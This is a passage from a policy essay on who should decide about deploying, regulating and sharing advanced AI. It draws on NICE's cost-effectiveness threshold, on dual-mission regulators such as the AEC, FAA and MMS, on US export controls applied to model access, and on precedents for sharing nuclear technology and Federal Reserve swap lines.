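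Some patients lose from the threshold because the NHS budget is limited. In its own assessments, the health department assumes that other NHS care produces one QALY for about £15,000. If that is right, funding a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes two healthy years from other patients for each one it provides. The patients who receive the medicine are easy to identify, and its manufacturer can lobby with them, but the people who lose care elsewhere have no campaign of their own because nobody can identify them.

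In December 2025 the UK government agreed with the United States to pay more for new medicines in return for three years of tariff-free exports of British medicines and medical devices. It then proposed letting ministers set NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, and the power took effect in March 2026. NICE (2026) applied the government's new range of £25,000 to £35,000 from April. The government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the threshold a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. NICE still chooses its other methods and decides on individual medicines itself.

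On paper, this is close to the division that Majone and Tucker would want. Elected politicians set the most that can be paid for a year of healthy life, and experts determine which medicines meet that limit. Similarly, in the release example, ministers would decide how much weight to give losses, and an agency would estimate the gains and losses.

Ministers took this power in an unsatisfactory way. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation, 76 per cent opposed letting NICE skip consultation on changes that followed from a minister's order, but the government went ahead. The Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* reports that the government also refused to publish its detailed assessment of the American deal, saying this would harm Britain's economic interests and trade relations. *Parliamentary committees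 ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal* (Bone, 2026) reports that in September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value. Voters can remove the ministers responsible, but they can't yet see the government's estimate of who pays for the deal.

Outside estimates differ widely. In July, Cross, Claxton and Hill calculated in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the whole deal would cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. They expected about 229,000 additional deaths if the money came from other care, with larger effects in poorer areas. The drug industry's trade body estimates that up to 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers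 say*).

A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that Cross and colleagues counted the cost of the new medicines but not their health benefits. It applies the same method to a pay rise for English hospital doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which hardly anyone would take as a reason to refuse the rise. The reply is right that the estimate leaves out benefits, so 229,000 deaths is not the deal's net effect. But it doesn't show that the net effect is positive, and it agrees that the government should publish its assessment.

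AGI's effects on jobs and prices would be harder to estimate than the effect of NHS spending on deaths, for which researchers have many years of data. NICE's record suggests that letting ministers make the distributive choice improves accountability only if they must also publish its expected effects.

### Whether compensation could make deployment an efficiency-oriented task

Majone leaves compensation to elected governments. If they paid it in full, the weight on losses would no longer matter in the release example. If the government released the model now, took 40 from the people who gain and gave it to the people who lose, the gainers would keep 60 and nobody would be worse off. Under staged release without compensation, the gainers also have 60, but other people lose 5. Releasing now with compensation is therefore at least as good for everybody.

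Taxes also cost something to collect and may discourage useful work. Let *c* be the amount that the gainers give up for each unit that reaches the losers. If the government compensates everyone fully, the gainers keep:

*release now: 100 − 40c*

*staged release: 60 − 5c*

These are equal when *c* is 8/7, or about 1.14, as before. But *w* was a value judgement, while economists can estimate *c* from evidence about taxes. If full compensation were certain, the choice of pace would be mostly technical, and a legislature could reasonably delegate it. This is the strongest argument for treating deployment as an efficiency-oriented task.

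Partial compensation has a much smaller effect. If the government covered half of all losses at no extra cost, the break-even weight would rise only from 1.14 to about 1.29, and the agency would still be choosing between the two groups.

Governments would also struggle to identify everyone who lost out and to measure their losses. They can compensate a clerk whom a firm dismisses on a known date, but they can't easily identify a graduate whom no firm hired, or work out how much a company lost because its competitor got a model first. Some losses, such as the standing that comes with a skilled profession, may have no fair price.

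The British medicines deal shows that elected politicians can decide who gains and who loses without compensating the losers. Cross and colleagues point out that the NHS has to fund the deal from budgets set six months before the government agreed to it. Unless the government adds money, patients who lose other care will get nothing in return.

#### Late compensation

Late compensation may fail even if the government eventually pays in full. A family that can borrow only at 15 per cent a year would do about as well with 20 paid today as with 40 paid in five years. By then they might have sold their home, and the skills that could have got them another job might be out of date.

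The losers also have less power to demand compensation after release. Before release, developers want permission, and a legislature can refuse it until they agree to a tax. Afterwards, the developers already have permission and may have moved their profits abroad. If AGI has made most people's work less valuable, workers can no longer put much pressure on anyone by striking.

A promise to compensate people later is another commitment problem, because the government has less reason to keep it once the model is in use. People who foresee this will oppose a release that could have benefited everybody.

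The legislature can reduce the problem by first passing the tax and the payment formula, and by allowing release only once the money is in a fund. An independent body could then make the payments, since Alesina and Tabellini's objection to delegating redistribution applies mainly where nobody can write a clear formula. Without such a law, a decision about the pace of deployment is a distributive choice, and elected politicians should make it.

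Compensation does less to justify delegating access decisions. Although a government can repay a firm for lost sales, at least roughly, it can't repay an opposition party for an election it lost because only the governing party had AGI.

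## Whether one agency can both promote AI and keep it safe

Most governments want their AI companies to grow quickly and also want the companies' models to be safe. No test can determine how much speed a country should give up for safety, or how much weight to give the people who lose from a new model. Knowing the industry best therefore does not by itself qualify an agency to handle both growth and safety.

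Suppose the law requires an AGI agency to promote innovation and protect the public, without ranking these aims. A developer asks to deploy a model. Three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 to 1 per cent, but would let a foreign rival release first. The agency could defend approval as promotion and delay as protection. Either way, it would be deciding how much danger a commercial lead is worth, which is the kind of choice that Majone and Tucker reserve for elected politicians. Legislators would also find it hard to show that the agency had failed, because it could always excuse a poor record on one aim by saying that success on the other required it.

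Having two aims isn't always this harmful. The Federal Reserve has to pursue both high employment and stable prices, but official figures on both come out every month, so critics can see which one it has favoured. There are plenty of figures on AI promotion, such as investment, new models and market share, but far fewer on safety.

### Why the measurable aim wins

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some of which an employer can measure better than others. Rewarding the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, may get higher scores but less curious pupils. This helps to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the work well.

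An agency can face the same problem without paying anyone a bonus, because its leaders want credit for what they achieve. Suppose that it has 100 staff, with *p* of them working on promotion and *s* on safety, and that the value of their work to the public is

*V = √p + 2√s*

The square roots mean that each extra person adds less than the one before. The public does best with 20 people on promotion and 80 on safety. But outsiders see all the results of promotion and only a share *m* of the results of safety work, so the agency's head gets credit for

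*√p + 2m√s*

She gets the most credit when *p/s = 1/(4m²)*, which gives these results:

| Share of safety results that outsiders see | Staff on promotion | Staff on safety | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | 17.9 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If outsiders see a quarter of the safety results, the agency reverses the best split, although no company has bribed or even lobbied anyone.

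Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests two remedies. The employer can weaken the reward for the measurable task. In the example, if ministers gave the agency only a quarter of the credit it deserved for promotion, its head would go back to assigning 20 people to promotion and 80 to safety. Few ministers would give so little credit for investment and jobs. The employer can also put the measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. A legislature could give 80 people to a safety agency and 20 to a promotional one, and neither agency could then move staff to the other's work. The safety staff might still work less hard than they should, but they would have no easier task to turn to.

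In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) expects American federal agencies to do consistently worse at a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a more measurable one, because success at it brings them fewer rewards. According to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), such conflicts are especially hard to resolve at agencies that manage public land. A forestry agency, for example, can count the timber it sells much more easily than it can measure the health of a forest.

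### Four agencies that had two missions

#### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission built the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the commission found that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, many more than an earlier study had estimated. The commission kept their work from the public until 1973. At hearings in 1972, some of its own specialists questioned the systems meant to cool a reactor in an emergency.

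Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Many of the NRC's staff came from the old commission. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found traces of the old promotional attitude at the NRC, and found that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

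#### The Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 an airliner belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Investigators found that the FAA had supervised the airline poorly. Later that year Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority, but left most of its organisation unchanged.

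Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and FAA staff did not fully understand the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification in 2020. When a panel blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, investigators mainly blamed Boeing, but again found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

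#### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) recounts that the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, decided within a month to split the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 leasing, safety and revenue each had its own office. Five years later Congress's auditors found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

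Salazar may have misdiagnosed the problem. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) agrees that the MMS failed to restrain BP, which was drilling the well. But the staff who collected royalties worked mainly in Colorado, under different managers from those who oversaw drilling in the Gulf. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on a Middlebury College website, argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it hurried BP's permits through. If so, the pressure to drill came from politicians, and a split inside the department would not remove it.

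#### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry found that the agency and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off its power, but the agency had not made the owner act.

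In September 2012 Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority issued stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors. In 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, blocking a reactor at Tsuruga because its owner could not rule out an active fault underneath.

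### Whether separation made these industries safer

Japan provides the best evidence that separation works, since the new authority has refused a powerful company something it badly wanted. But public anger and stricter laws came at the same time as the new structure, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The three American cases are less encouraging. Deaths on US airlines fell steeply after 1996, but flying also became safer in other rich countries.

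The four cases are also a biased sample. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) notes that policymakers overhauled regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and Fukushima. Agencies that combined two missions without a disaster drew no such attention, so a list of famous failures may make combined agencies look worse than they are. Carrigan's later book of the same name challenges the view that competing missions caused these three failures.

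Separation couldn't give regulators knowledge or staff they lacked. Boeing's engineers understood the 737 MAX better than the FAA did, and removing a sentence about promotion from the FAA's mandate didn't change that. A regulator that depends on a company for information may come to see problems as the company does. This is one form of capture, the tendency of regulators to serve the industry they regulate. AI testers similarly depend on developers for information. In the numerical example, a separate safety agency with only 20 staff would do no more safety work than the combined agency that neglected safety.

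Separating the two roles is therefore worthwhile, but it removes only one of several causes of weak regulation. It works best when the new agency also has its own experts and the power to refuse approval.

### The American and British institutes

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center, has since replaced "AI" in the center's name with "super intelligence".

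NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which mixes several kinds of work.

- It tests models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.
- It is the industry's main point of contact in the government and helps it to write voluntary standards.
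- It represents American interests abroad, guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works to ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

The mandate does not rank these aims. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy first among the centre's focus areas, and the secure deployment of AI fourth.

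The centre cannot approve or block a model, so it has less room to trade safety for growth than the Atomic Energy Commission had, but it chooses what to test and publish. The models named in its recent public assessments, such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, are Chinese, according to NIST, while its agreements with American developers provide for sharing results in confidence. Confidentiality is reasonable because developers might not cooperate if the centre published every weakness it found. But an agency that wanted to help American companies sell their models would also publish the faults of rival models and keep those of American models private. Outsiders would therefore have reason to discount the assessments even if they were accurate.

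Congress may write the double mission into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would have the centre both measure AI risks and "ensure continued leadership" by the United States in developing AI. It would give the centre no regulatory powers, authorise 20 million dollars a year and expire after five years. No government in the country could use information that developers supplied under the bill to regulate their related activities. The two aims would conflict more seriously if Congress gave the centre wider powers, as some have proposed.

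Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer than the American centre to having one mission, which is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It does not license models or promote the industry. When ministers changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they concentrated its work on crime and national security and said it would not focus on bias.

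Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department, whose ministers also court AI companies. On the day the institute was renamed from the AI Safety Institute, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A minister who received an alarming test result about a company's model might be negotiating an investment with the same company. Elected politicians are entitled to weigh safety against investment, but this minister could do so without anyone else seeing the result. Parliament could prevent this by requiring the institute to report to a parliamentary committee as well.

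### A government that buys or builds what it licenses

Governments also want AGI for themselves. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) notes that Pentagon contract terms can become de facto rules for the whole industry. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls this "regulation by contract" and finds it inadequate. A buyer negotiates for what it needs, which may not include the public's safety.

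The University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which the Pentagon took the position that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A military buyer can reasonably argue this, but a safety regulator that adopted the same position would have settled the main question before testing anything.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers. Three days after signing the order, President Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both documents. The memorandum also requires models that the agencies adopt to be reliable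 and controllable. But the NSA is an intelligence agency, and it may find a model more attractive because of the same hacking ability that would lead a regulator to restrict it.

A government that also controls whether developers can release their models has more leverage over them. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the Trump administration's voluntary arrangements as de facto licensing. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company that rejects the government's terms as a customer has reason to wonder whether the refusal will count against it when it next needs the government's approval.

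The 1974 reform shows how a government AGI project could end up with little independent oversight. Congress gave an independent regulator control of civilian reactors but left the nuclear weapons plants largely under the agency that ran them. In 1988 Congress set up an outside safety board for the weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations. The next year the FBI raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats near Denver, over suspected environmental crimes. If the government builds AGI itself, the project's managers could ask for a similar exemption on grounds of secrecy, and the most capable model in the country might then get the least independent scrutiny.

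### The cost of delay

An agency that cares only about safety will ignore what people lose while they wait. Suppose each month of delay leads to 1,000 deaths that a new model would have prevented by speeding up medical research. The first month of extra testing prevents 5,000 expected deaths from accidents, the second 2,000, the third 800 and the fourth 300. Someone who weighs both kinds of death will stop after two months, for a net saving of 5,000 lives. An agency that counts only accidents will continue, and after four months the net saving will have fallen to 4,100.

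Blame also pushes regulators toward caution. People injured by an approved model know who approved it, but patients who die waiting for a delayed medicine don't know that the delay killed them. In the multi-task example, by contrast, outsiders overlook safety work. A combined agency may be too lax before a disaster, while a safety agency may be too cautious after one.

Nuclear power shows both dangers. Since 1978 the NRC has authorised only two new reactors that have gone into commercial operation. High building costs and cheap gas explain part of this. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Fifty years after the split, politicians had again made the regulator give some weight to promotion. In Japan, the economists Neidell, Uchida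 and Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the reactors closed led to more than 1,200 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. Many reactors had closed before the new authority existed, so it wasn't responsible for all of these deaths.

Critics of AI controls make a similar argument. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits imposed in June 2026 could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The president had already traded some oversight for faster innovation in his executive order. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, and the signed version gave it 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

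Combining functions can also give an agency better information. Carrigan reports that supporters of the Federal Reserve said supervising banks gave it data that helped it set interest rates. An AI agency that worked with developers on new products might likewise notice dangers sooner. But a law could require two separate agencies to share what they learn, so this is a weak reason to merge their missions.

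#### Ranking, weighing and overriding

A legislature can make an agency consider the drawbacks of delay in several ways, one of which is to rank the agency's objectives. In 2023 the British Parliament gave financial regulators a secondary objective of helping growth and competitiveness, which they may pursue only where compatible with their main duties. Ranking works if the first objective sets a threshold the agency can meet, such as a limit on risk. Without one, the agency can always pursue more safety, and the second objective never counts. For AGI, ranking therefore depends on how well anyone can measure safety.

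Another possibility is to require the agency to weigh costs against benefits, but the agency would then decide the trade-off itself unless politicians also set the terms. The US Department of Transportation, which is led by a cabinet member, values preventing one death at roughly 13 million dollars, and the FAA uses that figure when it assesses new rules. A similar figure could guide routine decisions about AI, such as how long to test for a fault that might cause a few accidents. It would be much less useful for decisions about a small chance of catastrophe, because the result would depend mostly on a disputed probability.

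For decisions of that size, it seems best to have two separate agencies and an elected politician who decides between them. The safety agency would publish its finding without considering commercial benefits, the promotional agency would make the case for release, and the politician would give reasons for the decision. The US Endangered Species Act works roughly this way. Wildlife officials judge whether a federal project would threaten a species' survival, and a committee of mostly senior members of the administration can exempt the project, but only if five of its seven members agree. The wildlife officials' finding stays on the record, so the committee can't pretend that the project is harmless.

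The arbiter must not be a party to the dispute. A president could reasonably settle a dispute between a safety agency and a private developer's supporters, although the developer might be a friend or an enemy. If the model belonged to the government, or the armed forces were waiting to use it, the president would be a party. The legislature would then be the better arbiter, and it would need to get the findings directly from the safety agency.

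## Who may decide to share AGI with other states

A leader who wants to share AGI with another country usually negotiates the deal and also judges whether it is safe. This conflict of interest is a reason to delegate to an independent body. But democracies hardly ever delegate foreign policy, and their reasons for keeping it with elected politicians apply much better to some ways of sharing AGI than to others.

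### Four ways to share

A state can give an ally access to a model, hand over the model's weights or designs, share the income and other benefits, or build AGI jointly with other states. These forms of sharing differ in what the other state gets and in whether anyone can undo them.

| Act | What the other state gets | Can the first state undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving access | Answers from a model that stays on the developer's servers | Mostly, within hours |
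| Handing over weights or designs | A working copy, or the means to make one | No |
| Sharing benefits | Money, cheap use of the model, or products made with it | It can stop future payments |
| Building jointly | A share of control | It can leave, but its partners keep what they have learned |

The law and policy journal Just Security points out that whoever holds a model's weights can run it without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Access without the weights is less dangerous but can still do lasting harm. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation. Cutting off access afterwards doesn't remove what the laboratory has already copied.

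### Why Locke left foreign affairs to judgement

In chapter 12 of the *Second Treatise* (1690), John Locke called the power over war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with foreigners "federative". He thought it "much less capable to be directed by antecedent, standing, positive laws" than domestic government. A law can tell a country's own subjects in advance how to behave, but foreigners don't have to obey it, and the right response to them depends on what they do and on how their plans and interests change. So Locke left the matter to the "prudence and wisdom" of whoever held the power.

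A fixed rule for sharing AGI could fail when circumstances change. Suppose a legislature orders an agency to give access to any ally that has no advanced AI programme of its own and keeps its computers secure. A year later, one ally threatens to start a programme unless it gets better terms. Another elects a government that is close to a rival power, but its computers remain secure. Under the rule, the agency can't bargain with the first ally and must supply the second. The legislature could instead tell the agency to share AGI whenever this serves the national interest. The agency could then respond sensibly to both allies, but it would also decide what the national interest is.

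Decisions to share AGI with other states also lack a measurable objective. No statistic tracks how well a country treats its allies in the way that the monthly inflation figure tracks prices. If an alliance holds for ten years after a state shares a model, historians may still disagree about whether the sharing helped.

Locke's argument favours elected politicians only when combined with those of Majone and Tucker. Locke was writing when a monarch conducted foreign policy, and a permanent council of experienced diplomats might have more prudence than most presidents. But if no law can specify the aim, whoever holds the power must choose it, and in a democracy, voters should be able to remove the person who makes such a choice.

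Elected leaders can also bargain over several issues at once. They might offer access to a model in return for military bases, lower tariffs or a promise not to sell chips to a rival. An agency responsible only for AI has nothing else to offer and no right to decide whether such a trade is worthwhile.

Locke also argued for keeping the federative power with the executive because federative and executive power both need the force of the whole society, and he feared "disorder and ruin" if two people could command that force separately. This is persuasive for sharing model weights that an ally's armed forces would use. It has little to do with sharing income, which requires accounting more than military force, and for which a legislature could write a formula.

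### President and Congress

The US Constitution divides Locke's federative power between the president and Congress. The president commands the armed forces and negotiates with other states. Two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and Congress regulates foreign commerce, declares war and controls spending. In practice, presidents make most international agreements without a treaty vote, under an existing law or on their own authority.

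Courts have never drawn an exact boundary between the president's and Congress's powers in foreign affairs. In 1936 the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, a phrase that presidents' lawyers have quoted ever since. Justice Robert Jackson offered a more useful guide in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has done nothing, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. In 2015 the Court held that only the president may recognise foreign governments, but it added that the president is still subject to the ordinary checks of Congress in foreign affairs.

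Under this scheme, a president needs Congress most when sharing costs public money. Without an appropriation, he can't pay other countries a promised tenth of the government's AGI income or finance a joint project for long. But a private developer that owns the model can supply allies at its own expense unless the law prevents it, so the government's main power is to refuse permission. Congress has given most of that power to the executive.

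### How export-control law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the rules and licences. The act exempts this work from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules and from most ordinary review by the courts. Congress has therefore delegated a large part of foreign economic policy, but to officials whom the president can dismiss.

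A model's weights fit this law best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Controlling weights could therefore prevent a developer's own foreign researchers from accessing them.

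It is much less clear whether the law also covers ordinary use of a model. The government took the view that it does in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Wheatley (2026) noted in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that the directive also applied to citizens of allied countries. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model.

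Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the directive had a sound legal basis. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers but never its weights or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

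The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's dangerous answers, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. This would be a reason to block those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require showing that the model's filters don't work. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after its Canadian teams lost access.

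The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access from abroad. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law did not cover such access, which seems right. An official used a private letter to require permission for foreigners to use American models, though Congress had not decided to require it. Elected control of this kind is weaker than it looks because, although voters can replace the president, their representatives never debated the rule.

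A later rule shows how closely the president's advisers direct export policy. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, but not to models. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

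### Sharing nuclear technology

American law has dealt with a comparable problem, the sharing of nuclear technology, since 1946. The technology is dangerous, allies want it, and a government can't take back a design once it has shared it.

#### Britain loses its partner

British scientists worked with the Americans on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed on terms for this work, and in 1944 they agreed to continue it after the war. Few members of Congress knew about either agreement, and American officials could not find their copy of the second one. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any country. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, reportedly told Churchill later that there would have been no act if he had seen the wartime agreement.

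Britain decided in 1947 to build its own atomic bomb, tested one in 1952, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that same year, which made Americans more eager to pool research with their allies. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States exchange weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed an agreement that July, and it is still in force.

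Roosevelt was at fault because he made a commitment that needed Congress's support without telling Congress. Congress then broke a promise it didn't know about, and a close ally spent years duplicating American work. This reflects badly on elected control, but an independent commission that knew nothing of the promise would probably have done no better. A president who secretly promised an ally the weights of an AGI model would be taking the same risk.

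The 1958 amendment also counts somewhat against Locke. Congress wrote a standing rule about which allies may receive the country's most dangerous secrets, and the rule has lasted almost 70 years. It worked because legislators had a particular country in mind and let the president decide what to share with it.

#### Agreements that go before Congress

Civilian nuclear trade follows a fuller procedure. Before American firms can export reactors or large amounts of fuel to a country, the two governments must make an agreement, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the law that requires it. The law sets conditions, such as inspections and a right to the return of materials if the other country tests a bomb. The president sends each agreement to Congress and can bring it into force after Congress has been in session for about 90 days, unless Congress passes a resolution against it. To exempt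 a country from one of the conditions, he needs Congress to vote in favour.

In the normal case, the president's agreement takes effect if Congress does nothing, so opponents have to organise a majority and probably override a veto to stop it. An agreement that needs an exception takes effect only if Congress votes for it. A similar law for AGI could let agreements on access proceed unless Congress objected, but require a vote in favour before anyone handed over weights.

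#### Fuel for Tarapur

Once a 123 agreement is in place, the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses individual shipments. In 1963 the United States promised to supply fuel for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1978 Congress passed a law that, after a two-year grace period, barred nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons unless they accepted international inspection of all their nuclear plants. India had not accepted such inspections.

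1. In May 1980 the NRC's commissioners unanimously refused to license about 38 tons of fuel for Tarapur, because India did not meet the condition in the law.
2. In June President Carter overrode them by executive order. The 1978 law let him do so if refusal would seriously damage the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, or otherwise endanger national security. He argued that cutting off the fuel could free India from its promises about Tarapur, and he wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
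3. Congress could then block the shipment if both houses voted against it. In September the House of Representatives did so by 298 to 98, but the Senate let the fuel go by 48 to 46.

Each institution did a job it was suited to. The NRC could establish whether India allowed the inspections, which is a question of fact. It had no special ability to judge whether supplying India, which had broken the spirit of one agreement, would keep it in another. Carter made that judgement publicly, and members of Congress had to go on record about it. Someone who thinks he was wrong can still accept that he had the right to decide.

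The procedure has since become weaker. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto the result. Opponents of a shipment like Carter's would now probably need two thirds of both houses to block it. Legislators who want a real say over the transfer of AGI weights should therefore require their approval in advance.

### The Federal Reserve's choice of countries

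An independent body once chose which foreign countries received something they badly needed. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that only elected politicians may share a country's resources with other states.

Banks outside the United States had borrowed heavily in dollars before the financial crisis, and by 2007 private lenders were reluctant to renew the loans. Foreign central banks could lend their banks euros or won, but only the Federal Reserve could create dollars. Under a currency swap line, it gave another central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two agreed to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a fixed date, up to about three months later. The foreign central bank lent the dollars to its own banks and bore the loss if they failed to repay.

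The Fed opened the first two swap lines in December 2007, for the eurozone and Switzerland. By the end of October 2008 there were 14, and at the peak that December foreign central banks owed the Fed about $580 billion. Congress did not vote on any of this. The Fed relied on its general power to deal in foreign currencies.

Most of the choices were fairly obvious, because they covered large financial centres and rich allies. The four emerging economies that received swap lines on 29 October, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, needed more justification. The Fed's staff argued that they were large and financially important, had followed sound policies, and were hurt by trouble that had started elsewhere. Other countries asked for a swap line and did not get one. Iceland, whose banks collapsed that month, had to seek help from the International Monetary Fund and its neighbours. The economists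 Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha later found that the four chosen countries stood out from other emerging economies mainly because American banks had lent so much to them.

The transcript of the Fed's October meeting shows that its officials consulted both the Treasury and the State Department about the four emerging economies. Neither department had a legal veto, but the Fed recognised that it was choosing among foreign countries and did not want to surprise the people responsible for foreign policy. The Fed made the choice, rather than elected politicians, but it did not act alone.

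Several features made this easier to accept. The Fed could tie each line to its own mandate, since foreign banks that urgently needed dollars were pushing up borrowing costs in the United States and might have had to sell American assets. The loans were short-term, and borrowers repaid them in full. If a line had turned out to be a mistake, the Fed could have declined to renew it.

Giving an ally access to a model for a narrow purpose can have the same features. Suppose an agency with a mandate to protect American computer networks gives foreign telecom companies temporary use of a model that finds security flaws, because an attack on those companies would spread to the United States. This is close to a swap line, and an independent body could reasonably manage it in consultation with the foreign ministry. Handing over the model's weights has none of these features, and the other country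 would have no date by which to return them.

Politicians can also abuse a power like this. In October 2025 the Treasury, which answers to the president, offered Argentina a 20-billion-dollar swap line shortly before elections there. Trump said the United States would not be generous if the party of his ally Javier Milei lost. Some people would call this legitimate foreign policy and others an abuse of public money. The Fed would have found it hard to attach such a condition, because it has to justify its swap lines by their effect on American markets.

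### Keeping a promise to share the benefits

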